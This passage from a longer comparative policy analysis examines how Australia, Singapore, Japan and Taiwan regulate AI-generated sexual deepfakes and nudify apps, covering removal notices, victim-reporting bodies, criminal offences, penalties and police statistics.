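In September 2025 the communications minister, Anika Wells, had announced a broader plan to ban AI apps that create deepfake nude images, along with stalking tools that victims cannot detect, as Rintoul reported in *Deepfake abuse app ban*. A journalist later asked her whether platforms would face consequences for leaving such apps up, and she said they would, according to an Australian Government transcript.

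The first legal text came a year later. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft for public comment, contained a short part on "fake nude material". It would apply to an app or website in either of two situations:

- its designers built it for the predominant purpose of generating fake nude material; or
- people predominantly use it for that, whatever its purpose.

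eSafety would need only reasonable grounds to believe that one of these was true. It could then send a removal notice to an app store or search engine, which would normally have 24 hours to remove the app, the links to it or its advertising. eSafety wouldn't need a complaint or an identified victim.

The second condition stops a company from escaping by calling its product a photo editor. The word "predominantly" also excludes most general chatbots. A small app that makes 1,000 images a day, 600 of them fake nudes, would meet the test. A chatbot that makes ten million images a day, 1% of them fake nudes, would not, although it would produce 100,000 fake nudes. The test targets services with no other serious purpose, which may not be the ones that make the most fake nudes. Grok would almost certainly have fallen outside it, even at the height of the scandal over its images. Arkansas's law,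 which covers any image generator without reasonable safeguards, has no such limit.

An app store or search engine that ignored a notice would risk a penalty of up to 6,000 penalty units, or about $10.9 million. *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Mallesons, equates 60,000 units with about $109 million, and the figure here is calculated from that. Companies could challenge a notice in a tribunal, and eSafety would have to report each year how many notices it had given.

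This is narrower than the word "ban" suggests. Under the part on fake nude material, eSafety would have to find each nudify service, judge its purpose or use, and then order other companies to stop leading people to it, but a website removed from search results would still be online. The part would not make it an offence to run or use a nudify service, and its notices would not go to the service itself.

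Parliament seems to have widened the power before passing the bill. The draft's part on fake nude material had no blocking notices, but the final Act lets eSafety issue them as well as removal notices, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The Act kept the test of predominant design or use and raised the penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices. These powers are already in effect.

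The new power partly closes the gap for adults, because the test does not depend on who uses a service. The three services that returned with age checks are still nudify services, so eSafety could now try to have them delisted or blocked. That would be awkward, because the companies had just done what eSafety asked. It might also make other companies less willing to pay for age checks, if the checks no longer guarantee that they can stay open. For adult victims, however, it is much better that a service stays closed than that it reopens with age checks.

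### What the Digital Duty of Care Act asks of AI services

The notices are a small part of the Act, whose main purpose is to replace the codes and standards with one general obligation. An official review had found that the existing approach, which relied on removing harmful material and on industry codes, could no longer cope with the scale of online harm. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), the review also predicted that a duty not tied to particular technologies would last longer as AI changes.

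Under the new duty, companies must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them before people come to harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) lists AI chatbots, games and apps among the services covered. Services must assess their risks in writing every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). AI chatbots also may not build emotional intimacy with children (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). The website of a café or a bookkeeper falls outside the Act because the risk is low.

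How much this helps victims of AI-made sexual images depends partly on which material the duty covers. In Mallesons' account of the September draft, services had to protect everyone from seriously harmful material, and children from a longer list that included pornography and bullying. The firm's examples of seriously harmful material include child sexual exploitation and terrorist propaganda but not sexual deepfakes of adults, though it didn't present them as a complete list. If such images count only as pornography, the duty would require services to keep children from seeing them but not to protect the women they show. The draft allowed the communications minister to add new kinds of harmful material, so a minister could fill such a gap without a new Act.

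Mallesons describes a duty to provide a safe online environment for a service's users, but the woman in a synthetic sexual image has usually never used the service that made it. She is more likely to use the social network where the image appears, so the duty may help her more against that network than against the service that made the image.

The answer will affect who can sue. Under the September draft, only eSafety could enforce the duty. The government needed votes from the Greens, a minor party, to pass the bill in the Senate, so it agreed to let individuals and groups sue companies that breach the duty. The Act also sets up an external complaints body as a faster alternative to court. A victim might now sue a large platform that ignored an obvious risk from synthetic sexual imagery, or perhaps a chatbot company whose product made the images. Suing a small nudify company abroad would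 be much less useful, because the victim might win and never collect the money.

The Greens also obtained higher penalties. The government had proposed a maximum of $109 million, but the final Act allows up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Wells said this was between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%. Five per cent exceeds $109 million only for companies with revenue above about $2.2 billion, so the change matters for the largest platforms but hardly at all for nudify services.

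The duty starts about a year after the Act became law, in late 2027. Until then the codes and standards remain in force, and eSafety can use them alongside its new notices. The draft would have repealed them when the duty began. Companies that have just built age checks to meet the codes will have to show that the same checks satisfy the new duty. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published five days before the final vote, lists the notices for fake nude material separately from the duty, so eSafety can use its power against nudify services before the duty starts.

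### The objection that the Act threatens free speech

The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it a "blank check for political censorship". Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokeswoman, objected that it rested on undefined concepts of harm, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and fines of 5% of revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

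The argument is that a platform risks an enormous fine for leaving up a harmful post, but usually risks only an annoyed user for deleting a lawful one. If it can't tell what the law prohibits, it is safer deleting more. Mallesons raises the same concern and adds that the Act may spread age checks across much of the internet, because a service must know which users are children to treat them differently from adults.

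eSafety rejected the warning, as iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports, and argued that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. The point seems to be that a platform has a commercial reason to keep popular posts online. That is true of a post that draws a large audience, but much less so of an unpopular opinion or an awkward artwork, which earns the platform almost nothing and could still bring a fine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the law gives people more choice, because they can turn off feeds that an algorithm selects. This answers a different complaint, since control over a feed doesn't help someone whose post the platform has deleted.

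In the dispute over the minister's power to add new harms, the Liberal Party, the main opposition party, pointed out that Wells had confirmed she would make the final decision. She replied that the Senate could strike down any rule she made. The Nightly's *Social media laws* reports that she cited her response when Grok began letting users "nudify" photos, a response nobody in the Senate had tried to overturn. The Senate's veto is a real check, but companies have a weaker remedy. Mallesons notes that under the draft, a company could ask a court only whether the minister had made a legal error, not whether the decision was a good one.

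Most of these objections concern the general duty and apply much less to the notices for nudify services. Under the draft, a company could ask a tribunal to reconsider such a notice, and the test covers only services whose main product is fake nudes. The notices would still prevent some lawful expression, such as an adult using one of these apps on a photo of herself. That loss seems small compared with the harm, and other image tools can serve the same purpose. Parliament could have passed the notices on their own and avoided most of the argument. Instead, it put them in the same Act as the duty, and Taylor has promised to repeal that Act if his party wins the 2028 election. By then, the duty of care may have been in force for only a few months.

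## Singapore: fast removal for victims

Australia's new notices let eSafety act against a nudify service before anyone complains. Singapore's Online Safety Commission, which opened on 29 June 2026, waits for a victim to report a particular image and then tries to get it offline quickly. Singapore learnt from eSafety when it set up the Commission, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore's online harms agency to start on June 29*, but it already had criminal offences that covered most sexual deepfakes. (All amounts in this section are in Singapore dollars.)

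### The criminal offences

In 2019 Parliament added offences on intimate images and child abuse material to the Penal Code, Singapore's main criminal statute. They cover making, distributing, possessing and accessing intimate images, as Koh explains in *OSRA, OCHA, POHA* (2026).

A member of parliament later asked whether Singapore would follow South Korea and Britain in criminalising the making or keeping of sexual deepfakes. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, replied in *Criminalisation of the Creation or Possession of Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images* that Singapore's laws generally covered such conduct. Possessing or gaining access to an altered sexual image was already a crime, even for someone still producing it. The Seoul doctoral student, who apparently kept his deepfakes to himself, could therefore have faced charges in Singapore.

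The 2019 definition of an intimate image covered only pictures made by altering an existing image or recording, so a realistic nude that an AI system generated from scratch could fall outside it. 백 and 박 see the same weakness in the Korean article. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *First Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill* explains that the 2025 amendments extend the definition to fully synthetic images.

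Parliament passed the amendments on 4 November 2025, and the government is bringing them into force in stages. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Law passed for scammers, mules to be caned*, the amendments also clarify that producing any intimate image without consent is an offence, and that child abuse material includes realistic computer-generated images of children even if no real child is involved. Prosecutors could already charge some makers with possession, but a separate production offence should help when a maker has deleted the files.

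In November 2024, student-athletes at the Singapore Sports School created and circulated deepfake nude photos of other students, and police opened an investigation. The 2019 offences could apply to a pupil who made the pictures from real photos and to anyone who shared or knowingly kept them. Sim Ann, a home affairs minister, told Parliament a year later that distributing minors' intimate images in bullying cases already carried severe punishment (Sim, *Second Reading of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Bill*, 2025).

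But a prosecution does not remove a picture from a chat group. Rahayu Mahzam, the minister of state who presented much of the new online safety law, used the same school case in her *Second Reading Opening Speech* (2025) to explain that the law would also let the students in the pictures, or their parents, ask a regulator to have the images removed.

### How platforms responded before

Platforms had previously taken four days or more to respond to victims, according to *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims* (Lee and Koh, 2026). *Singapore moves to tighten online safety laws* (Connected to India) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said platforms "more often than not" failed to remove genuinely harmful content that victims had reported.

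Victims could go to court instead, but most respondents to a 2023 survey preferred quick, permanent removal to suing. Rahayu Mahzam cited the survey, which was run by SG Her Empowerment, a non-profit that supports victims of online harm. Of the respondents who had decided against legal action, 28% gave cost as the reason.

### Who can report, and which images count

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 lets Singapore citizens, permanent residents and long-term foreign residents report to the Commission for free. Parents and guardians can report for anyone under 18, and other people can report for a victim who authorises them in writing.

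A victim of online harassment or stalking must first complain to the platform and give it 24 hours to act. Victims of intimate image abuse, child abuse images and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harass them) can go straight to the Commission. Rahayu Mahzam said that victims should normally go to the platform first, but not for the most serious harms. The exception makes sense for sexual images, because anyone who saves a copy during those 24 hours can post it again after the original is removed.

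The Commission began with five of the 13 harms listed in the Act: the three that victims can report directly, plus harassment and stalking. The category for deepfakes, "inauthentic material abuse", will start later. It covers realistic but false depictions of what someone said or did, such as a doctored photo that makes a person's car appear to have hit a pedestrian.

Intimate image abuse covers most synthetic sexual imagery because it includes pictures altered or generated by any means. The Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025), the version introduced in Parliament, gives two examples: a victim's face pasted onto the body of someone having sex, and a realistic AI-made video of the victim in a sexual act.

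The definition covers only pictures that show the person's genital or anal region or a woman's breasts, bare or in underwear, or that show the person in a private act such as showering or having sex. An AI-made picture of a colleague in a bikini may therefore fall outside it. The same may be true of the AI-made videos of Renae Cheng, a content creator, described in AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026). The videos showed a stranger kissing and groping her, and a harasser abroad had posted them on TikTok for two years. TikTok told her the videos did not break its rules, and some of her relatives did not understand that they were fake.

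Cheng could still report the videos as online harassment, which covers sexual or indecent material likely to cause distress. The requirement to go to the platform first would not delay her, because she had already complained to TikTok several times. For a new victim, it would keep a similar video online for at least another day.

The bill is less clear about openly fake images. The definition excludes any picture that no reasonable person would believe depicts the victim, and the bill's example is a face pasted onto a cartoon. A photorealistic nude with a prominent "AI-generated" label plainly depicts the victim, but nobody would think she posed for it. Under the bill, such a label is enough to exclude a picture from the category of inauthentic material abuse. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to intimate images, an offender could move a case from the fast route to the slow one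 by adding a label.

### Directions, blocks and fines

The Commission can issue a legally binding direction once it has reason to suspect that one of the five harms has occurred. It can direct the person who posted an image to take it down and stop posting similar material. It can give the same instructions to the administrator of a group or page, and may also require them to warn visitors about past directions. It can require a platform to block users in Singapore from seeing the image, or to restrict the offender's account.

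Six services have extra duties: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone Forums, a local discussion site. The Commission can tell them to disable access to identical copies as well as the image the victim reported. Telegram and WhatsApp are not on the list, so victims may have to find and report each copy there themselves. Synthetic sexual imagery spreads easily in private groups, as South Korea's Telegram scandals showed.

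The Commission can order an app store to remove an app in Singapore, or an internet provider to block a website, only after someone ignores a direction. Rahayu Mahzam said the Commission would use these orders only after careful consideration, because they affect every user in the country.

Ignoring a direction is a crime. An individual faces a fine of up to $20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. A company faces a fine of up to $500,000, plus up to $50,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. These fines are small for a global platform compared with Australia's new maximum of 5% of revenue, so the threat of a block probably matters more than the fine. The Commissioner can arrange a remedial programme, such as volunteering, for a young offender, and officials may take this into account when deciding whether to prosecute.

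Foreign posters like Anthony Rotondo are a smaller obstacle under this system because the Commission does not need their cooperation if the platform complies. However, a direction to a platform protects the victim only from viewers in Singapore. Some sites go further. *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases* (Koh, 2026) reports that a pornographic website removed a video of a victim after receiving a direction in the Commission's first month.

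### Identifying and suing the offender

Victims who want to sue an anonymous offender can ask the Commission for help. The Commission can require a platform to hand over a user's name or contact details, and can pass them to the victim for limited purposes such as a court claim. According to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), victims must apply within 12 months of the harm or of discovering it, whichever is later. If the offender gave the platform a false name and a disposable email address, the platform's records may not identify them.

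The Act also gives victims new grounds to sue posters, group administrators and platforms. Posters are liable for sharing the material, and administrators for knowingly running a space that facilitates abuse. Platforms and other administrators are liable if they do not respond reasonably to a victim's formal notice. Courts must award at least $5,000 for each intimate image, even when the victim cannot prove a financial loss. The Act caps a platform's liability at $500,000 per case.

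For a man who posted 12 videos, as Rotondo did, the minimum would be $60,000. The money would go to the victims, whereas his Australian fine was a penalty for breaking the law. Collecting the money from someone abroad with few assets would be just as hard.

Large platforms have fixed deadlines for answering these notices, while the Commission sets the deadlines in its own directions case by case. *Govt will work with designated platforms to respond faster to online harms* (Chee, 2026) lists 12 services with fixed deadlines, including Telegram, WhatsApp and Reddit. The table shows how the rules apply to different kinds of image.

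| AI-made image | Likely category | Complain to platform before the Commission? | Deadline for a large platform after a victim's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an adult | Intimate image abuse | No | 6 hours |
| Realistic picture of an adult in underwear | Intimate image abuse | No | 24 hours |
| Realistic nude of a child under 16 | Image-based child abuse | No | 6 hours |
| Victim's face on a sexual cartoon | Possibly online harassment | Yes | 48 hours |
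| Realistic video of a stranger kissing the victim | Possibly online harassment | Yes | 48 hours |

A platform that misses a deadline can defend itself in court by showing that it could not reasonably have acted in time. The longest deadline is half the earlier four-day response time, and the six-hour deadline is a sixteenth of it. But these are legal targets, and platforms may not meet them.

### The first two months

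The Commission received about 200 reports in just under four weeks and more than 500 in two months, or roughly eight a day over both periods. South Korean police reports peaked and then fell sharply within weeks because a scandal had driven them. Singapore's steadier rate looks more like ordinary demand than a backlog, though two rounded totals can't establish that.

Most reports concerned doxxing and online harassment, according to *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026). Intimate images, child abuse images and stalking together therefore made up less than half. The headline figures do not separate out AI-made images, but some cases involve them. In the podcast interview *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026), Commissioner Francis Ng discusses an AI sextortion case that stayed with him.

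Sardar also reports that more than 90% of the reports referred to platforms had been resolved. This sounds better than the earlier record, but it excludes reports that the Commission did not refer. If the Commission had referred 300 of 500 reports and platforms had resolved 270, they would have resolved 90% of referrals but 54% of all reports. "Resolved" could also mean that the platform removed an image, restricted an account or gave a good reason for doing neither.

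The percentage also does not measure speed, which is the Commission's main purpose. The best test would be how many hours it typically takes for an image to disappear after a victim reports it, including the Commission's own handling time. The Act's deadlines do not apply to the Commission, and Ng has promised only to act as quickly as possible. The Commission's 40 staff may easily manage eight reports a day, but eight more categories of harm have yet to be added.

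The reports also cover only a small share of online harm. SG Her Empowerment surveyed 1,048 citizens and permanent residents in April 2026, and a quarter had experienced some online harm in the past year. Across the country that would be hundreds of thousands of people, while the Commission's early pace implies about 3,000 reports a year. Many of those experiences were probably too mild to report. Among respondents aged 15 to 34, men were more likely than women to say they had been the subject of fake intimate images. Umbach and colleagues found a similar pattern for digitally altered images.

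### Forms, delays and unaware victims

In a Straits Times article carried by AsiaOne, victims welcomed the Commission but objected to the paperwork. They must fill in separate forms to get an image removed, to seek compensation and to identify an anonymous offender. Each platform also has its own form, and a criminal investigation requires a police report. One woman who had been threatened with AI-made sexual images of herself asked how many times she had to be "retraumatised". Others wanted the Commission to say when they could expect an answer.

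Edwin Tong, the law minister, accepted part of this criticism in September. He said the government wanted platforms to put a simple notice form on their own sites, ask only for necessary information, and work towards shorter deadlines. He also said platforms should act on a credible report even if the victim can no longer find the original post, which often happens when an image moves into a closed messaging group.

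Simpler forms would not help people who don't know that an image exists. The Commission assesses only the reports it receives, whereas eSafety can investigate on its own initiative. In the Sports School case, a student who didn't know about the pictures could not have reported them, though another victim's report might have led the Commission to the same chat group.

A complaint-led system lets victims decide whether to seek help, which matters because they may not want officials to examine the images. It also gives the government less reason to monitor what people post. Starting with people who have asked for help is a sensible use of a small agency's staff.

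The approach is much weaker against nudify services. A service may show an image only to the user who requested it, so the person in the photo has nothing to report. Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, has other powers that partly make up for this. It can order social media platforms to take down child sexual exploitation material. Its codes also require large platforms to look for such material, and require app stores to keep under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. As in Australia before the new notices, these rules do more for children than for adult victims.

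### How much power the Commission has

The Commission can act on a suspicion, even if the only evidence is the victim's account. The government considered a stricter test, "reasonable grounds to believe", but chose "reason to suspect" so that the Commission could act in time. Police use the same threshold for some protective action. The lower threshold means the Commission will sometimes order the removal of a lawful post.

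The trade-off is easy to defend for sexual images. Wrongly hiding a consensual nude for a few weeks does limited damage, while leaving a fake one online that long can be devastating. The low threshold is harder to justify for harassment, where angry but fair criticism may look abusive. The Commission can consider whether a post was reasonable or fair comment, but the officials who decide on removal also make that judgment.

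Those eligible, including victims and the people or companies that received a direction, can ask the Commissioner to reconsider within 14 days, then appeal to an independent panel for $200, and finally seek judicial review. The panel has six members, with expertise in fields such as law and clinical psychology. If the Commission directs only the platform, the person who posted the material is not a recipient and can challenge the removal only if the regulations make them eligible. The platform can challenge it, but has little reason to spend time defending one user's post.

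Independence from ministers is another concern. The digital development minister appoints both the Commissioner and the appeal panel, and can add new kinds of harm to the list. Rahayu Mahzam told Parliament that the minister may give broad guidance but that the Commissioner makes the final decision in every case. The bill's wording was broader, letting the minister give "general or special" directions on how to use the powers and requiring the Commissioner to follow them. It also exempted public agencies from the Commissioner's directions and from lawsuits under the Act.

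The government responds that it will add harms judiciously and that reviews and appeals will correct mistakes. The design also limits some of the risk to political speech, because public agencies cannot file reports on their own behalf and people who complain about false or defamatory statements will generally get only a right of reply. The Commission does not yet take complaints about such statements, so its treatment of sexual images is weak evidence of how it will handle disputes over criticism of powerful people.

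## Japan and Taiwan: relying on existing law or writing a specific offence

In early December 2026 Japan still had no national offence for sexual deepfakes, and its police relied on obscenity, defamation and child pornography laws that parliament wrote for other material. Taiwan created a specific offence in 2023. Neither changed its law on deepfakes of adults when South Korea did in October 2024, so both could serve as comparisons for the Korean amendment.

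### The older laws Japanese police use

In May 2025, while Japan's parliament was debating a law to promote AI, legislator Takeya Toshiko asked whether the bill would help prevent AI-made child pornography and sexual images. Kiuchi Minoru, the minister responsible, answered that if existing laws could not easily deal with a case, the government could investigate and give guidance or advice. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to parliamentary records by 国会まるごとナビ, points out that the answer set no deadline for removing images.

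| Offence | Maximum prison term | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distributing obscene material | 2 years | The picture must be explicit, and someone must distribute it |
| Defamation | 3 years | Someone must publicly harm the victim's reputation, and the victim must file a complaint |
| Sharing child pornography with many people | 5 years | The picture must show a real child |
| Keeping child pornography out of sexual interest | 1 year | The picture must show a real child |

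Japan's obscenity offence protects public morals, so it doesn't matter whether the woman in the picture consented or is real. In April 2025 police arrested four people for selling AI-generated posters of naked women who don't exist. In practice the test is mainly whether the genitals are visible, which is why commercial pornography blurs them. A man who posts a fake topless picture of a colleague, or a fake sex video with the usual blurring, may therefore commit no obscenity offence.

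Defamation fits the harm better, because it protects the victim's reputation. Police relied on defamation and copyright law when they made Japan's first deepfake pornography arrests in October 2020, over videos with celebrities' faces. But defamation involves a public statement of fact about someone. 上田 notes in *ディープフェイクと刑事法* that "deepfake", in its narrow sense, means media made to deceive people. Many sexual deepfakes, however, deceive nobody, because the people sharing them say they are fake. A defendant can argue that such a picture makes no factual claim about the woman. Sending a picture to one friend may also not count as public.

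Japan's 2014 law against revenge pornography doesn't close these gaps, because it covers pictures taken of the victim but generally not fabricated ones.

None of these offences covers an adult who makes a sexual image of another adult and keeps it. In August 2026, advertisements spread on social media for a service that turns one photo into a pornographic video and says it has more than 300,000 users. Higuchi Kazuma, a lawyer, told ENCOUNT that no current law could stop it (*「好きな子をAVに」 写真1枚で性的動画をAI生成*, 2026). A post on a technology blog quotes his view that purely private use is probably legal (秋山, *「好きな子をAV女優に」30万人が使った生成AIサービスから、エロと技術と、最後は愛の話まで*, 2026). A Korean user who did the same would risk seven years in prison. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for Northern Ireland's legislators, calls the Korean law one of the most comprehensive on the subject.

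### Whether the picture shows a real child

The child pornography law has the heaviest penalties of the three, and it also punishes possession. It could therefore apply to people who make images and never share them, but only if the image shows a real child. Japan's Supreme Court confirmed that limit in January 2020, when it upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics of naked girls from old photographs. The judges upheld it because the graphics depicted girls who had really existed, and said that pictures of children who do not exist fall outside the law.

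An AI-made nude of a real pupil combines her face with a body that is not hers. Japan's child pornography law probably applies if judges ask whether people would recognise her, but it may not if they ask whose body the picture shows. South Korea's Supreme Court took a view close to the second approach in its 2025 ruling on composites, but Korean law also covers pictures that are clearly recognisable as a child. Japanese law has no such category, so the same reasoning there would leave only defamation and obscenity law.

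*令和7年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026), a report by Japan's National Police Agency, describes five cases from 2025. In one, a man photographed a girl at the childcare facility where he worked, combined her picture with a woman's naked body and kept the result. If he never shared it, neither obscenity nor defamation applies. That leaves only the possession offence, and he could argue that the body wasn't a child's.

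Existing law is easier to apply to three of the other cases because the images were shared. A boy at junior high school, which Japanese pupils attend from about 12 to 15, used AI to turn a girl's social media photo into a nude and sold it to other boys. An assistant at a high school gave yearbook photos of girls to someone who sexualised and posted them, and the assistant then reposted the results. A man who made sexual images for money took an order from a high-school boy for a picture of a girl and posted it online with the boy's agreement. In the fifth case, an unidentified person threatened to spread a sexualised picture of a boy unless he paid in electronic money, which is attempted extortion whatever the picture shows.

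Japanese police have used the child pornography law against AI-altered photos. In August 2026 they arrested a 32-year-old company employee from Himeji on suspicion of breaking that law and of defamation, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. He had allegedly turned photos of a 12-year-old girl at sports events into nudes and shared them in an online group of more than 1,000 people. He admitted the allegations. Police also planned to refer to prosecutors a 17-year-old boy who had asked for the pictures.

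Police also suspect him of posting similar images of three women in their twenties. The Tokyo Reporter's *Hyogo man accused of creating AI deepfake porn of woman* (2026), apparently about the same man, describes an arrest over obscene images of real women. Prosecutors can bring the child pornography charge only over the images of the girl, although he allegedly used the same method for her and the women. A conviction on that charge might help settle whether the law covers images with an AI-made body, but less so if he pleads guilty and nobody argues the point.

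### Local rules and the national AI law

Tottori, a rural prefecture in western Japan, has tried to avoid the problem by changing the definition. Since April 2025 its ordinance on protecting young people has banned making or providing sexual images produced by processing a real minor's face with AI, regardless of whose body they show. Later that year the prefecture added an administrative fine of up to 50,000 yen, or a few hundred dollars. This is mild, since national law lets local ordinances carry up to two years in prison. The fine may suit a 14-year-old offender but is unlikely to deter an adult who sells images. A local ordinance also does little to protect children in other prefectures, even though the images spread nationwide.

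Japan's parliament has been willing to regulate AI outputs in another field, passing a law in July 2026 that requires labels on AI-generated images and videos in election campaigns on social media, as The News International's *Japan enacts new election law mandating AI labels on social media* (2026) reports. A similar label would do little for victims of sexual deepfakes.

The AI law that Kiuchi was defending passed in May 2025. It lets officials investigate companies, as they did with Grok, and give them guidance, but it has no penalties. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add some. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes a new duty on providers of advanced AI services that concerns preventing cyberattacks. It would not obviously apply to a small company that makes sexual videos from photos.

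### What Japanese police count

Japan's National Police Agency first published figures on sexual deepfakes of under-18s in December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates* (2025). It counted 79 cases from January to September of that year. It has since reported 110 cases for 2024, the first year in the published series, and 114 for 2025. In August 2026 it announced 123 cases for the first half of the year, up from 60 in the same period of 2025. The breakdown for 2026 comes mainly from Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026).

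| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 114 | 123 |
| Victim in junior high school | 66 | 79 |
| Victim in high school | 32 | 38 |
| Victim in elementary school | 6 | 3 |
| Other or unknown victim | 10 | 3 |
| Offender a classmate or from the same school | 65 | 83 |
| Offender met the victim online | 10 | 7 |
| Someone else, or unknown | 39 | 33 |

Saitama Shimbun's *ＡＩ性的画像、上半期は１２３件* (2026) describes the 123 as cases that police became aware of, so these figures are not counts of crimes or arrests. The agency's definition for 2025 covers sexual images of under-18s made with generative AI or similar tools, where the person who came forward was still under 20. It excludes images of adults, a woman who learns at 25 that a classmate made such a picture of her at 15, and children who never find out or tell nobody.

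The role of AI is also uncertain. For 2025, police confirmed generative AI in 24 cases and an image-editing app in two. In the other 88, statements or the look of the picture suggested that such tools had been used, but police could not identify them. 秋山 reports 38 confirmed cases for the first half of 2026.

Jiji plausibly attributes the doubling to the spread of AI and better image editing. Greater awareness could also explain much of it, since the big jump came after December 2025, when the agency first publicised the figures and planned flyers and school lectures. If the agency's releases used the same definition, there were 60 cases from January to June 2025, 19 from July to September and 35 from October to December. The summer dip fits a problem centred on schools, which close for much of that period.

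In March 2026 the education ministry also asked schools across the country to use new material on preventing sexual deepfakes of and by students, in a notice titled *性的ディープフェイクによる児童生徒の被害・加害防止のための広報啓発資料の活用等について* (2026). The ministry warned that offenders could misuse pictures from school events and yearbooks.

The breakdown by offender fits either explanation. Cases with an offender from the victim's school rose from an average of 32.5 per half-year in 2025 to 83, about 2.6 times as many. All other cases rose from 24.5 to 40, about 1.6 times as many. The school campaign would have affected the first group most, but pupils may also have taken up the new tools fastest.

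Little is known about how these cases end. The agency's *令和7年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026) explains that police consider the victim's feelings and either pursue charges such as defamation and obscenity or give guidance and warnings, but it doesn't break the 114 cases down by outcome. 秋山 writes that police had referred only two people to prosecutors by the end of June in connection with the 123 cases in early 2026, and blames uncertainty about which offence applies.

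That figure needs caution because it comes from a blog. The word he uses normally means a referral without arrest, so the figure may omit anyone police arrested. Some cases from May and June would still have been open. Another explanation is the offenders' age. Children under 14 have no criminal liability in Japan, and many junior high pupils are 12 or 13. Police would deal with them through warnings or the child welfare system even if parliament created a new offence.

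The charity ChildFund Japan surveyed 2,060 people aged 16 to 24 online in May 2026, half of them men and half women, for *性的ディープフェイクについての若者オンラインアンケート調査報告書* (2026). The survey's results do not depend on complaints to police, and repeating it could show whether young people's experience is changing. However, it excludes junior high pupils, who are under 16 and made up 64% of the victims in the latest police figures.

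### Taiwan's offence of making false sexual images

Taiwan also used existing law at first. In October 2021 police arrested Chu Yu-chen, a YouTuber who had sold deepfake pornography of more than 100 women, including politicians and online celebrities. Prosecutors relied mainly on the law protecting personal data. The case helped persuade the legislature to add a chapter on sexual privacy and false sexual images to the Criminal Code, which took effect in February 2023.

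Article 319-4, as enacted, punishes anyone who uses computer synthesis or other technology to make a false sexual image of another person, if three conditions hold:

- the maker intends to distribute the image or show it to others;
- the image is false and concerns a real person;
- it is capable of harming that person.

In Taiwan, the maximum penalty for making a fake sexual image of someone is five years in prison and a fine of NT$500,000, about $16,000. The same maximum applies to distributing one, and it rises to seven years and NT$700,000 for distributing for profit. Distributing a real intimate image without consent also carries up to five years in prison.

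Taiwan's wording solves several of Japan's problems. A conviction doesn't depend on whether genitals are visible, whether viewers believe the picture is real, or whether it amounts to a statement of fact. The phrase "other technology" also avoids disputes over which tool someone used. But making an image without intending to share it is not an offence, and neither is keeping or viewing one of an adult. The Seoul doctoral student might therefore have escaped conviction in Taiwan.

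On these points the article is close to South Korea's law before the 2024 amendment. Taiwan's prosecutors still have to prove intent to distribute, which is easy if the maker has posted a sample or quoted a price but difficult if police find only images saved on his computer.

### Removing images in Taiwan

The 2023 reforms also require internet platforms to restrict access to material or remove it when the authorities notify them of a suspected offence. For sexual images of children, a separate law sets a 24-hour limit for doing so. The reforms require platforms to keep the related records for 180 days, because quick removal could otherwise destroy the evidence investigators need to identify who posted an image.

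Victims in Taiwan can go to the Sexual Image Processing Center, a government service that passes complaints to platforms. Its *案件處理分析* for 2025 reports 2,478 complaints about 6,687 web addresses, including 1,521 from victims and 823 from members of the public who had come across the images. In Singapore, a stranger can report only with the victim's written authority. Taiwan's approach makes removal more likely when the person shown doesn't know about the image, but officials may also examine pictures of people who never asked for help.

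The Center flagged only 23 of the 6,687 addresses as deepfakes under Article 319-4, about one in 290. It counted 3,781 under the offence of sharing an intimate image without consent and 2,906 under the law on child sexual exploitation. Those two categories account for all 6,687 addresses, so the 23 are also counted in them. Staff may not have applied the deepfake label to every fake picture of a child, because the child exploitation law already covers those. They may also fail to recognise some fakes.

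Even so, the Center seems to deal mainly with real images. In 1,074 of the 1,521 victims' cases (70.6%), an online contact spread the image, while classmates and friends did so in only 24. Men made up 40% of the victims. This looks more like extortion by strangers who persuade people to send pictures than like the school deepfake cases in Japan, though pupils may take such cases to a teacher or the police instead.

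The Center's overall removal rate appears to be 96.4%, which would leave about 240 addresses online. The rate was about 99% for social networks, messaging services and blogs, but 96% and 89% for the two types of pornographic site. Forty-three companies removed everything within the time limit. These rates cover all sexual images, and the 23 flagged deepfake addresses are too few to affect them.

The Center also referred people to StopNCII in 3,274 consultations. This service turns an image into a digital fingerprint that participating platforms use to block copies. It helps most if the victim has the image before it spreads, which is common in extortion but rare with a deepfake made in secret.

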